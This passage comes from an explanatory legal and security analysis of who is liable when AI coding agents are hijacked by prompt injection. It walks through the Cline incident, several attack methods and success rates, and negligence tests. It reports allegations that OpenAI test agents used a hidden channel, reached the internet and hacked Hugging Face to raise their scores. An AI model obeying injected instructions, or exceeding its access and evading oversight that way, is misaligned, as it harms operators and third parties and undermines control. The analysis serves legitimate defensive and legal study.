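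Choi and colleagues also provide some of the best evidence that defences can help. They ran a larger test on simulated tasks such as email and banking, using GPT-5.2, which OpenAI has since superseded. Without any added defence, conventional injected instructions worked only 0.2% of the time, while forged data worked 49% of the time. The conventional attacks came from an existing collection, so the low figure is weak evidence of how the model would fare against an attacker who adapts to it. CaMeL, a defence that tracks where each piece of data came from, stopped all the forged-data attacks in its strictest form, but the agent then completed only 36.5% of its ordinary tasks, down from 86.5%. A lighter defence, which adds random labels that an outsider cannot guess, reduced the attack success rate to 28.7% and barely affected ordinary work.

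The disagreement is therefore partly about what counts as a fix. Nobody has built a model that can always tell whose instruction it is reading, but software around the model can block particular kinds of misuse if the operator accepts a less useful agent. A party that says the problem is unfixable may only mean that it is unwilling to give up that much usefulness.

### Four questions about each permission

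Hardy traced the error to a decision to grant a permission, and an investigator can look for similar decisions after a hijacking. The investigator can list every permission the attacker used and ask who granted it, whether the task needed it, who could have narrowed it, and what drawbacks narrowing it would have had.

The table applies these questions to Cline. It assumes the attack followed the likely but unproven route from the triage agent through the cache to the npm token. Every row except the last depends on that assumption.

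| Permission | Who granted it | Did the task need it? | Who could have narrowed it, and at what cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start the agent by opening an issue | Cline (the project), through an option offered by Anthropic (the agent vendor) | Yes, to sort strangers' issues automatically | Cline, by having a maintainer start each run, which takes time. Anthropic, by blocking open access for agents with powerful tools, which would restrict some customers |
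| Run commands and edit files | Cline | No | Cline, by shortening the agent's list of tools, at almost no cost |
| Write to the cache used by the nightly job | GitHub (the code host), by default | No | GitHub, by making the cache read-only for runs that outsiders can start, which stops those runs saving components for later. Cline, by building releases without the cache, which adds a few minutes |
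| Publish ordinary releases with a nightly credential | Cline, under the registries' rules | No, the nightly job only had to publish test versions | Cline, by using a separate name and account for test versions, which takes some setting up. The registries, by offering narrower credentials, which takes engineering work |
| Publish with the old npm token after 9 February | Cline, by mistake, and npm (the package registry) still accepted it | No | Cline, by revoking the right token, at almost no cost. npm, by making every active token easy to find, at an unknown cost |

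Cline appears in every row, and most of its options required little effort. Khan recommended restricting the triage agent to reading files and a few necessary GitHub operations, and keeping caches out of jobs that have publishing credentials. Cline told him that it had removed the cache from its publishing jobs on 9 February. It also said that its ordinary release process had required a maintainer's approval, but someone who could publish directly with a token could bypass that step.

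These problems are easier to see in hindsight. The triage job had no publishing credentials, and permission to write to a cache sounds harmless. Microsoft (2026) recommends that an automated agent never combine untrusted input, access to sensitive systems or secrets, and the ability to change things or communicate externally. Cline's agent had all three, so this rule would have exposed the danger without anyone having to trace the whole route. Microsoft's guidance dates from June 2026, too late for Cline. But Anthropic's *Security* (2025), as it stood a month before Cline added the workflow, already called open access a "significant security risk" and reserved it for workflows with extremely limited permissions.

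That warning counts for less because Anthropic did not follow it. RyotaK, a researcher at GMO Flatt Security, found the open setting in Anthropic's own example of an issue-sorting workflow, and reports that many projects inherited the weakness from it (*Poisoning Claude Code*, 2026). RyotaK told Anthropic about the problem on 17 January, a month before the malicious Cline release, and several rounds of fixes followed between February and April. Nobody has shown that Cline copied the example, and Cline chose its agent's broad set of tools itself. Still, a vendor's example is likely to influence customers at least as much as a warning in its documentation.

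GitHub's part is easier to overlook because it was a default setting. According to GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026), every workflow could previously write to the cache, including those that outsiders could influence. In June 2026, GitHub removed this permission for events that people without write access can trigger. Khan adds that GitHub had made tampering much quicker in November 2025 by changing how it clears full caches. GitHub (2026) conceded in its March security roadmap that too many vulnerabilities in such automation are easy to introduce and hard to detect. The June change shows that GitHub could protect every project at once, including those whose maintainers had never thought about caches, though it doesn't prove that the earlier default was careless.

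Cline had separate credentials for nightly releases, but the registries' rules allowed those credentials to publish ordinary releases too. The two stores for editor extensions tied each token to a publisher, so a token for the nightly version also worked for the ordinary one. npm could tie a token to a single package, but Cline published both versions of its command-line program in the same package. Projects can reduce this risk themselves by disabling traditional tokens when they adopt short-lived publishing credentials, as an expert quoted by The Hacker News advises.

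### Objections to the framing

Looking for excessive permissions helps less when the task needs every permission the agent has. A developer who asks an agent to review and merge a pull request has to let it merge. Choi and colleagues note that the developer in that attack could detect the deception by rechecking the code by hand, but this defeats the purpose of asking an agent to review it. In such cases, the investigator should examine the checks that came before the agent used the permission. In the forged-author case, for instance, the harness could have shown the user the author GitHub had recorded instead of relying on the model's account. The agent vendor builds the harness, so this was largely outside the operator's control.

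Control over a permission also does not determine who should pay. GitHub could have closed the route through the cache, but whether it owes Cline's users compensation depends on whether it had a legal duty to them, the terms of the contracts and the kind of loss they suffered. Hardy's question about who was to blame led him to redesign an operating system, which was reasonable for an engineer but would not have compensated anyone for the lost bills. The word "deputy" does not determine liability either, since "agent" has its own legal meaning. But the answers to the four questions can provide evidence for a negligence claim, because they show who could have prevented the harm and at what cost.

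A more troubling objection is that the confused-deputy framing can favour agent vendors. If everyone treats the model's confusion as unavoidable, only the operator's permissions are left to criticise. Anthropic advises users to review commands before approving them and to avoid passing untrusted content directly to Claude, and adds that no system is completely immune. This advice is sensible, but some of the weaknesses in Anthropic's product were unrelated to the limits of language models.

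Anthropic's documentation stated that GitHub apps could not trigger its agent by default. RyotaK found that one mode accepted any app, and anyone can register an app. The Next Web's *A single GitHub issue could have hijacked Anthropic's own Claude Code action* reports that Anthropic fixed the central flaw within four days. Microsoft later found that Anthropic had isolated the workflow's secrets from the agent's command tool but not from its file-reading tool. Anthropic fixed that within a week. These were ordinary software errors with ordinary fixes, and no one could reasonably expect an operator who relied on the documentation to find them.

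Vendors also differ in how well they contain a model's mistakes. Choi and colleagues used fake buttons to trick three web-browsing agents into clicking the wrong thing. The same attack failed against OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, which labelled the parts of a page with identifiers that an outsider could not predict. Models also sometimes resist attacks. According to The Next Web, an automated attacker tried to hijack a Claude-based code reviewer in February 2026, and Claude refused.

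The best reply to this objection is to apply the same four questions to the vendor. The vendor decides what a confusable model may do when it sets default permissions, writes example workflows and designs approval screens, and it usually knows more about the model's weaknesses than its customers do. Hardy traced the loss at Tymshare to the staff's decision to give access to the whole directory to a compiler that could not distinguish between the two parties whose authority it carried. A vendor that ships an agent with broad permissions makes a similar decision on behalf of every customer who keeps the defaults.

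## Whose act it is in law: attacker, agent and operator

Who could have narrowed a permission is a separate question from whose act the hijacking was. The attacker is the obvious answer to the second, but may have only posted text on a public website.

### Posting text as a computer crime

The main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes it an offence to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it. This offence is awkward to apply to a prompt injection because the attacker never logs in, and the agent has permission to use the operator's machine.

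An early case suggests this is not a complete defence. In 1988, graduate student Robert Morris released a self-copying program that spread across the early internet and disabled many computers. He did not log in to those computers himself, but a federal appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991, partly because the program used an email service and another tool in ways unrelated to their intended function. A prosecutor could argue that an issue tracker is likewise meant for reporting bugs, not for running commands on other people's machines.

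The Supreme Court read the Act more narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police sergeant had searched a licence-plate database in return for money. The Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to use the database and his motive didn't matter. An attacker's lawyer would say that the issue tracker was open too. The prosecution's best reply is that the relevant computer is the operator's machine, which was closed to the attacker, and that the attacker used the agent to get into it. This is the better argument when the agent runs the attacker's commands or sends out secrets, but it remains largely untested for prompt injection.

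Another offence in the same Act avoids the problem of access. It covers anyone who knowingly transmits "a program, information, code, or command" and so intentionally damages a computer without authorisation. Plain English can count as information, and damage includes impairing the integrity of a program, so the offence fits an attack that gets an agent to insert malicious code. It fits password theft less well, because copying a password leaves the original intact.

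Intent may be harder to prove. Text addressed to AI agents could be a joke, a protest or a researcher's test, and the prosecution would have to show that the writer meant to cause damage. Since 2022, the Justice Department's policy has been not to charge people for good-faith security research.

The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 fits these attacks more easily. Its basic offence is causing a computer to perform any function with intent to gain access to a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. Whether access is authorised depends on the consent given to the accused, so the agent's permissions don't help the attacker. Unauthorised acts that impair a computer are also an offence, and causing such an act counts as doing it.

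An attacker in the UK might still argue that a project that invites bug reports consents to whatever strangers post. The High Court rejected a similar argument in *DPP v Lennon* (2006), where a teenager had sent his former employer about five million emails. The court held that people who accept email do not consent to messages sent to disrupt their systems.

In the Cline case, whoever published the malicious release with a stolen token would be easier to prosecute than whoever wrote the issue title. Using someone else's credential to publish software without permission is a familiar kind of hacking, and prosecutors would not need to prove that anyone had hijacked the triage agent.

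Neither law is much use to a victim who wants compensation. The US Act lets victims sue, usually if losses reach $5,000 within a year, but it rules out claims for negligent software design, so they cannot use it against an agent vendor that was merely careless. The UK Act creates no right to damages. The attacker may also be unknown, as in the Cline case, live abroad or have no money. Operators and vendors rarely have the criminal intent these offences require, so claimants have to pursue them under civil law.

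### The deceived employee

Nobody can sue the coding agent, because it is not a legal person. Some scholars would change this, but no legal system currently treats AI agents as legal persons. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential 2006 summary of US case law, classes computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, even when the programs malfunction in unexpected ways.

Agency law, which determines when one person's acts count as another's, applies to coding agents only by analogy. The analogy is still worth testing because courts have long dealt with people who were tricked at work.

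Human agents have actual authority to do what they reasonably believe their principal, the person they act for, wants them to do. An assistant told to fix some failing tests has no authority to add a backdoor. But deception does not always remove authority. In Choi and colleagues' test, a developer asked for a fix only if a maintainer had recommended it. A human assistant shown a convincing forgery of the maintainer's comment might reasonably believe that the developer wanted the fix applied, and would then have acted with authority despite the harm that followed. It is unclear what a "reasonable belief" would be for a language model.

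Apparent authority protects outsiders who reasonably believe that someone is acting for a principal, provided that the principal did something to create that belief. A company arguably creates it by letting an agent merge code and answer contributors under the company's name. If somebody stole the company's token, the company has a better case that it did nothing to create the belief. But this doctrine mostly determines whether a deal binds the principal, and people harmed by malicious code are rarely trying to enforce a deal.

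The closest analogy is an employer's liability for its employees. An employer can be liable without being at fault, but usually only if the employee committed a legal wrong, such as negligence, in the course of the job.

| What the human employee did | Does the employer have to answer for it? | A comparable case with a coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Obeyed a stranger's suspicious request without checking it | Yes, if the employee was careless while doing the job | The agent follows a command in the title of a bug report |
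| Took reasonable care but fell for a convincing trick | Generally not, because the employee committed no wrong | The agent follows a normal-looking setup guide that leads to malicious code |
| Harmed other people to pursue a private grudge | Usually not | None, since a hijacked agent has no grudge to pursue |
| Had much more access than the job required | Possibly, for the employer's own negligence | The operator lets an issue-sorting agent run any command |

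In 2020 the UK Supreme Court held that the supermarket chain Morrisons was not liable for an employee who had published the payroll data of thousands of colleagues because of a grudge against the company. A hijacked agent also works against its principal, so an operator might hope for similar treatment. But the agent is more like an employee who has been fooled, because it is carrying out the operator's task, or something it has mistaken for part of that task.

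The analogy would produce some sensible results. A careful person would not run a command just because a stranger had put it in a bug report, so the operator of Cline's triage agent would probably be liable when the agent did so. The setup guide in Hall and Engelbrecht's demonstration might have fooled a careful person too, so the operator would have a better defence. But software cannot be negligent in law. A court would have to imagine a human in the agent's place, and it is hard to say how a human would have read text that was hidden from people and written for a machine. Unless a statute requires that comparison, courts are more likely to examine the operator's own conduct.

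It is also unclear who the "employer" would be, because the operator chooses the task but the vendor largely determines how the agent responds to what it reads. The House of Lords decided a similar question in *Mersey Docks and Harbour Board v Coggins & Griffith* (1946). The harbour board had hired out a crane and its driver to another company, and the driver negligently injured someone. The Lords held the board liable because it still controlled how the driver worked the crane, even though the hire contract described the driver as the other company's employee. By that reasoning, the vendor would bear some responsibility for a hijacked agent.

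### Electronic agents in contract law

Contract law already has rules for programs that act without supervision. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999 that every US state except New York has adopted, defines an electronic agent as a program that can act or respond without review by an individual. Under Section 14, such programs can form a contract even if no person knew of the programs' actions or reviewed the terms. According to the official commentary, an electronic agent is a tool, and whoever employs a tool is generally responsible for the results.

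If a hijacked agent orders an expensive cloud service, the seller could therefore argue that the operator has to pay. The operator's best answer would be that the order was the attacker's. Section 14 does not resolve this, because it establishes that a program can make a contract, not that every such contract binds the person who started the program. A separate rule in the Act attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act. Section 14 is even less useful to a downstream user whose passwords were stolen, since that user isn't relying on any contract the agent made.

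*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) came closer to a claim for harm. The airline's chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could apply for a bereavement discount after travelling. Air Canada argued that he should have followed a link to the correct policy. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, ordered the airline to pay $812.02 in damages and fees, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of a bill on AI liability. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) quotes the tribunal's reasoning. The tribunal took Air Canada to be suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity", called this "a remarkable submission", and said the chatbot was just part of the airline's website.

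*Moffatt* was a claim for negligent misrepresentation, and the tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. The decision is narrower than people often suggest when they cite it as making companies answerable for everything their AI systems do. It is good authority against blaming the software, although it does not bind other courts. But nobody had tampered with the chatbot, so the decision offers little help when a company blames a third person who manipulated the software.

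### California's AB 316

California has turned the main point of *Moffatt* into a statute. *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) added section 1714.46 to the state's Civil Code, in force since 1 January 2026. When a claimant alleges that AI caused harm, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the AI may not argue that it "autonomously caused the harm". The rule covers model developers, agent vendors, operators and any maintainer who uses an agent.

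The same section lets defendants bring any other affirmative defence, including evidence about causation or foreseeability, and evidence that another person or entity was at fault. Before the bill included these exceptions, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it, partly because they feared courts would exclude such evidence altogether. The Senate Judiciary Committee replied in June 2025 that claimants would still have to prove every element of their case and that defendants could still rebut it. In September, the Senate amended the bill to clarify which defences and evidence remained available, according to the California Legislature's later analysis, *AB 316*.

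The amendment matters because earlier documents indicate that the bill was meant to rule out arguments about foreseeability. In May 2025, the Assembly committee quoted another committee's view that defendants might say an AI system had acted unforeseeably, "a contention this bill seeks to foreclose". A claimant could cite that passage, but the final text expressly allows evidence about foreseeability, and a court should prefer the text to a comment on an earlier draft.

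The Assembly committee thought that nobody had used the forbidden defence in California and that it would probably have failed anyway. It also rejected TechNet's warning that the bill would impose strict liability. The Mondaq commentary *California Eliminates the Autonomous AI Defense* calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted", though it says some AI developers had attempted the defence. On either account, a claimant who cannot prove negligence or some other legal wrong gains nothing from section 1714.46.

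The statute should still allow a hijack defence. An operator who shows that an outsider took control of the agent is arguing about causation and another person's fault, both of which the statute leaves open, rather than claiming that the agent acted autonomously. The attacker could not escape liability by blaming the agent, since someone who hijacks an AI system has arguably "used" it.

Defendants would still have to word the argument carefully. The claim that an outsider planted instructions a reasonable operator could not have stopped is about people's conduct, but the claim that the agent chose to obey, and that the defendants never told it to, comes close to the forbidden defence. A jury also could not easily assign part of the fault to the agent, because the exception for other people's fault refers to a "person or entity" and a program is probably neither.

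The quality of the evidence could therefore decide the case, which gives operators a good reason to keep logs. Suppose a downstream user sues an operator in California, and the operator suspects a hijack but has lost the transcript. Without proof that an outsider was involved, the operator may only be able to argue that the agent did something strange by itself, a defence that section 1714.46 rules out. The claimant must still prove the rest of the claim, but the operator has lost its best chance of shifting some of the blame to the attacker.

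An operator who blames a hijack for the malicious code will probably have the most trouble arguing that the attack was unforeseeable, because vendors and security agencies have warned about prompt injection for years. Whether the attacker's crime breaks the chain of responsibility is a separate question in negligence law.

### LASST v. OpenAI

The first prominent test of section 1714.46 involves agents that had apparently not been hijacked. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 29 September 2026. The case arose from a July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

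OpenAI had been testing how well experimental models could carry out cyberattacks. LASST alleges that the company ran these tests without the classifiers it normally uses to stop high-risk cyber activity. It also alleges that about 1,200 agents communicated through a hidden channel and that about 700 took part in the attack, looking for data that would improve their test scores (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

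Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) gives the most detailed account of the alleged timeline. Agents reached the internet by 26 May and took control of an internal software tool on 26 June. OpenAI took the tool offline on 5 July but resumed testing two days later. On 10 and 11 July, agents used leaked credentials and a malicious dataset to break into Hugging Face, and gained administrative access to several of its systems in under 13 hours. Much of this comes from OpenAI's technical report and an independent report by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, so the parties are less likely to dispute the basic events than their legal meaning.

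LASST says that OpenAI broke California's anti-hacking law, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act. That Act lets the owner of the computer or data sue, which here would be Hugging Face. LASST instead relies on the Unfair Competition Law, which lets other people sue over unlawful business practices if they lost money or property as a result. It claims to have lost dozens of hours of staff time to briefing officials and the public about the attack. In 2023, the California Supreme Court accepted that an organisation can qualify by diverting staff time to counter a practice that threatens its mission, as long as it did not spend that time preparing the lawsuit. OpenAI will presumably question whether a few briefings are enough.

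LASST is seeking an injunction rather than damages. This court order would bar OpenAI from knowingly accessing computers without authorisation, whether directly or through agents. OpenAI called the attack a serious incident but the lawsuit "completely without merit". The case is at an early stage, with no reported ruling on LASST's claims as of early December 2026.

Knowledge may be the hardest issue, since the anti-hacking law applies to people who act knowingly. Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, reports two versions of LASST's argument. One is that the agents themselves knowingly entered Hugging Face's systems. The other is that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access with actual knowledge or "in willful blindness". Section 1714.46 stops OpenAI from blaming the agents' autonomy, but it does not attribute an agent's apparent knowledge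 to the company. The argument about employees is therefore safer for LASST, and the decision to resume testing on 7 July is some of its best evidence.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, brought a separate case on 16 November. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that he also relies on the Unfair Competition Law, adds a public nuisance claim, and seeks court orders and penalties of $2,500 for each violation. He alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major AI lab has identified, according to Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). A public prosecutor does not have to show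 a loss of his own, so this case could reach the main issues even if LASST's fails on standing.

Either case could help future victims of hijacked agents. A court might decide whether a company "causes" access to a computer when its agent breaks in, and whose knowledge counts. LASST's case could also produce the first detailed interpretation of section 1714.46. A ruling that OpenAI is responsible for its agents' intrusions would make it harder for any developer to treat its agent as an unrelated third party.

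Such a ruling would not resolve the central problem of a hijacking. Nobody alleges that an outsider steered OpenAI's agents, so the court has no attacker's fault to weigh against the company's. OpenAI also developed the models, set up the tests and removed the safeguards, whereas different parties usually do these things when a customer's coding agent goes wrong. An ordinary operator whose agent obeyed a hidden instruction could argue much more strongly that it did not know. LASST also seeks no damages, so its case will not determine how to divide a loss.

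No court appears to have ruled on who is liable for malicious code inserted by a hijacked coding agent. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* that Anthropic has warned that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question. Anthropic sells such agents and has an interest in describing the law as unsettled, but the apparent lack of rulings supports that description.

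## Testing each party for negligence

There is no ruling on hijacked coding agents to rely on, so a victim's lawyer would probably begin with negligence. The claimant has to prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused a loss that the law compensates. With malicious code, it may be harder to prove that the law compensates the type of loss than to prove that somebody was careless.

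### Duty

US law generally requires anyone who does an affirmative act to take reasonable care to protect others from unreasonable risks arising out of it, according to a comment reproduced in Recreation Law's *Restatement 2d of Torts, § 302* (2020). The comment comes from the Restatement, an influential summary of American case law. Operators do an affirmative act when they start agents and grant them permissions, vendors when they design and sell agents, and maintainers when they publish releases.

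When a party is instead accused of failing to act, Robertson, in *Negligence Liability for Crimes and Intentional Torts Committed by Others*, identifies two powerful defences: nobody has a general duty to protect other people from harm, and the criminal's act breaks the chain of causation.

Defendants will therefore want to describe their conduct as a mere failure to keep an attacker out. That description fits a maintainer who has abandoned a project other people still use, but not Cline, which built a workflow that let any stranger start an agent able to run commands, or a vendor that publishes an insecure example for customers to copy.

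A vendor might also argue that it owes care only to its own customers. Something close to that limit still applies to purely financial harm, but American courts began to abandon it for physical injuries in *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916), where a carmaker had to compensate a driver who had bought his car from a dealer. Working for free doesn't remove a maintainer's duty, although it may affect how much care a court expects.

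### What a careful party would have done

A court compares the defendant with a reasonable person in the same position, given what people knew at the time. Cline added its triage workflow on 21 December 2025. Six days earlier, *AI coding tools exploded in 2025* (Lazzaro, 2025), published in Fortune, reported that researchers had found critical prompt-injection flaws in tools from Cursor, GitHub and Google. The article quoted a security engineer as saying that no model provider had solved the problem. It also described an attack on Amazon's coding assistant, Q, in which a hacker altered the official extension to make the agent wipe users' files. The altered version passed Amazon's checks and stayed available for two days, though Amazon says that no customer resources were affected. A company that sells a coding agent could hardly claim that it was unaware of the risk.

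Published guidance helps a court decide what such a company should have done about it. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a non-profit whose security guides are popular with developers. Its *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet*, which covers the tools of 2026, advises developers to run agents in a sandbox, block their access to stored credentials, and never automatically accept an agent's actions in unfamiliar code. Agents that run automatically on a project's page should not have deployment credentials if they only need to read. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre and Microsoft also advise limiting what a hijacked agent can reach.

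This guidance is voluntary, so ignoring it is evidence of negligence rather than proof. It carries more weight when independent bodies agree on it, and less when it was published after the attack. A claimant relying on OWASP's advice in the Cline case would have to show that it was available beforehand. The agencies' advice is also fairly general. An operator can't tell from "use a sandbox" whether a particular agent may download packages, which many ordinary tasks require.

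An operator can be negligent even if it followed common practice. OWASP notes that many developers let agents act without asking, and an operator might argue that it did the same. Judge Learned Hand rejected a similar argument in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs had lost their barges in a storm that radio reports would have warned them about. Few tug owners supplied radios, but Hand still held the owner liable because an entire industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

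The level of care should also depend on what the agent can damage. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) classes code deployment as high-risk because failures can do significant but recoverable harm, and it warns against using safeguards designed for low-risk tasks. The categories are the researchers' own judgement, but a court would apply a similar principle. A volunteer maintainer may not need a security team, but anyone who publishes software that other people install should know how to revoke an exposed token.

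Vendor documentation can be evidence of negligence against both the vendor and the operator. Anthropic's warning about letting anyone trigger its agent gave operators a reason to be careful. It also shows that Anthropic knew about the danger while its own example allowed anyone to trigger the agent.

### How often attacks succeed

A court might want a more precise idea of the risk than a general warning provides. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) reports the results of a large public competition run by Gray Swan AI, a security company, with support from AI developers and the UK and US governments' AI institutes.

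Of the competition's 41 scenarios, 15 involved coding agents, 18 involved agents using other tools, and eight involved agents operating a computer screen. In each, the agent had an ordinary task, and the attacker could write in one place that an outsider could plausibly control, such as a code comment or the description of a pull request. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and hid this from the user in its final reply.

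The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 (about 3.2%) succeeded. The reported rates omit four scenarios from a pilot round. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest rate at 0.5%, followed by Anthropic's smaller Sonnet 4.5 at 1.0% and Haiku 4.5 at 1.3%. Moonshot's Kimi K2 reached 4.8%, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate at 8.5%. Across all models, attacks succeeded 2.51% of the time for coding agents, 4.82% for other tools and 3.13% for screen-operating agents.

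Dziemian and colleagues call their attack success rates an upper bound, because participants could see the agent's conversation and knew which action to aim for. The organisers had also asked vendors to switch off any extra filters. But the rates include beginners' failed attempts, whereas a criminal would reuse an attack that already works. The attacks that worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded against each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. Even Opus 4.5 failed at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios.

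Newer models do better against known attacks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published in September for Claude Fable 5.1, reports results on a fixed collection of attacks from Gray Swan's competitions. Attackers succeeded 0.1% of the time with one attempt. With 15 attempts, they succeeded 1.0% of the time overall and 0.3% in the coding scenarios. The best rival model's rate was 9.2% after 15 attempts. Anthropic upgraded Fable 5.1 on 9 November, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

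The same model did far worse against an automated attacker that had trained on the coding scenarios in the test. The attacker succeeded in 9.26% of attempts, or 2.05% when Anthropic added probes, which check what the agent reads for injected instructions. A stronger version of the attacker succeeded in 56.87% of attempts without the probes and 12.80% with them. Anthropic considers this a stress test, since real attackers rarely get to practise on their exact target.

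All the successful attacks in that stronger test, at least without the probes, hit Claude Opus 4.8, an older model that takes over when a filter detects a possible request for help with hacking. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. A claimant could argue that the filter exposed customers to hijacking by passing their requests to a more vulnerable model, and that Anthropic knew this. Anthropic could reply that the filter prevents worse harm and that the company is working on the problem.

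The success rate of hijacking attempts depends on the setting. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment in February 2026. When the model operated a computer through its screen without extra safeguards, the first attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success within 200 attempts was 78.6%. An expert witness who quoted only one of these results would mislead a jury about the risk.

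### When a precaution is worth its cost

Hand also devised the best-known test for deciding whether omitting a precaution was negligent. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a barge with nobody aboard broke loose, hit a tanker and sank. Hand compared the burden of a precaution, *B*, with the probability of harm, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*. Omitting the precaution is negligent if *B* is less than *P* × *L*. If the precaution only reduces the risk, its burden should be compared with the expected loss it prevents.

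Suppose an operator faces two attack attempts a year, each with a 5% chance of success, and a successful attack would cost $4 million. The expected loss is 2 × 0.05 × $4 million, or $400,000 a year. Restricting the agent's permissions would cost $30,000 a year and cut the success rate to 0.5%, which lowers the expected loss to $40,000. The restriction reduces the expected loss by $360,000 a year, twelve times its cost, so omitting it looks careless.

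The answer changes with the success rate. The table keeps the two attempts, the $4 million loss and the $30,000 cost, and assumes that at every success rate the restriction prevents nine out of ten attacks that would otherwise succeed.

| Success rate | Source of the rate | Expected yearly loss | Yearly saving | Worth $30,000? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | Fable 5.1, known attacks on coding tasks, up to 15 tries | $24,000 | $21,600 | No |
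| 0.5% | Opus 4.5 in the competition | $40,000 | $36,000 | Just |
| 2.51% | Competition average for coding | $200,800 | $180,720 | Yes |
| 5% | The example above | $400,000 | $360,000 | Yes |
| 12.80% | Fable 5.1 with probes, stronger attacker | $1,024,000 | $921,600 | Yes |

With two attackers a year, the restriction is worth its cost once the success rate exceeds about 0.42%. An operator with a very robust model could therefore argue that it was reasonable to omit the restriction. But even at a 0.3% success rate, a third attacker each year would make the restriction worthwhile, and an operator that lets any stranger trigger its agent can't safely assume there will be only two.

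These calculations are less exact than they look. Nobody knows how many attackers a given project will face, and a competition scenario may not resemble the operator's setup. *L* should include harm to downstream users as well as to the operator, and *B* should include the work that a restricted agent can no longer do. Judges usually instruct juries on reasonable care rather than on a formula.

The test is most persuasive when the precaution takes almost no effort. Cline could easily have given its triage agent fewer tools, so a court wouldn't need to know exactly how often attacks succeed to call the omission careless. A vendor can protect thousands of customers by changing one default, which makes even expensive engineering easier to justify. But the vendor also has to consider the customers who would lose a feature they use safely.

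### The person who clicked "approve"

Asking a person to approve each action is another precaution, but it also lets the other parties blame that person. If a developer approves a harmful command, the vendor can say that a human made the final decision. OWASP similarly holds that a developer who accepts and commits code is responsible for it, even if an AI system wrote it.

The anthropologist M. C. Elish warned in a 2019 article that the person nearest an automated system can become a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for a failure even if they had little control over it. This protects the technology and its maker, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

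There are good reasons to doubt that people review agents' actions carefully. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission requests. Most requests are harmless, so this doesn't prove carelessness, but someone used to approving requests may miss a harmful one. Syed and colleagues list the main weaknesses of agents that depend on human approval as approval fatigue and automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. Dziemian and colleagues say the records of an agent's actions are too long and complex for users to inspect effectively.

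OWASP warns that people reviewing an agent's finished code concentrate on the change they asked for and miss edits to unrelated files. It calls this the most common failure in reviewing agents' work but gives no figures. Lazzaro quotes a security executive at CrowdStrike who points out that an agent can produce hundreds of lines of code in minutes and wonders whether developers check them at all.

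Even so, approval can work as a safeguard. Akhawe and Felt studied more than 25 million browser warnings in *Alice in Warningland* (2013). Users clicked through about 70% of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections, but fewer than a quarter of the malware and phishing warnings in Chrome and Firefox. People evidently heed some warnings, and design makes a large difference. A human maintainer also stopped the most serious attack in AISI's July incident.

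A fair test would therefore depend on what the person could see. It is careless to approve a command that plainly sends a password file to a stranger's address. But a developer misled by a false approval screen, as in Choi and colleagues' attack, has a much better defence, and the vendor that designed the screen bears more responsibility.

Automatic approval changes who is responsible for the decision. In Claude Code's default automatic mode, often no person has approved the action, so a claimant would examine how well the vendor built and tested the classifier that reviews the agent's actions. In Anthropic's browser tests, 2.64% of attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded without safeguards, and none succeeded with automatic mode on. Anthropic's coding results cover only the probes. An operator can reasonably accept this default for everyday work, but should think harder before using it for an agent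 that can publish releases.

### When somebody else's crime breaks the chain

The claimant must also show that the loss would not have happened without the carelessness. Khan reported Cline's flaw on 1 January 2026, and somebody apparently tried to exploit it on 28 January. If Cline had removed the workflow promptly, there would have been no agent to hijack by then. But a victim of the February release can rely on this only by proving that the token leaked through that agent. Cline's later mistake is easier to connect to the loss, because the attacker used the token that Cline had meant to revoke. Revoking it would have prevented the release, however the token leaked.

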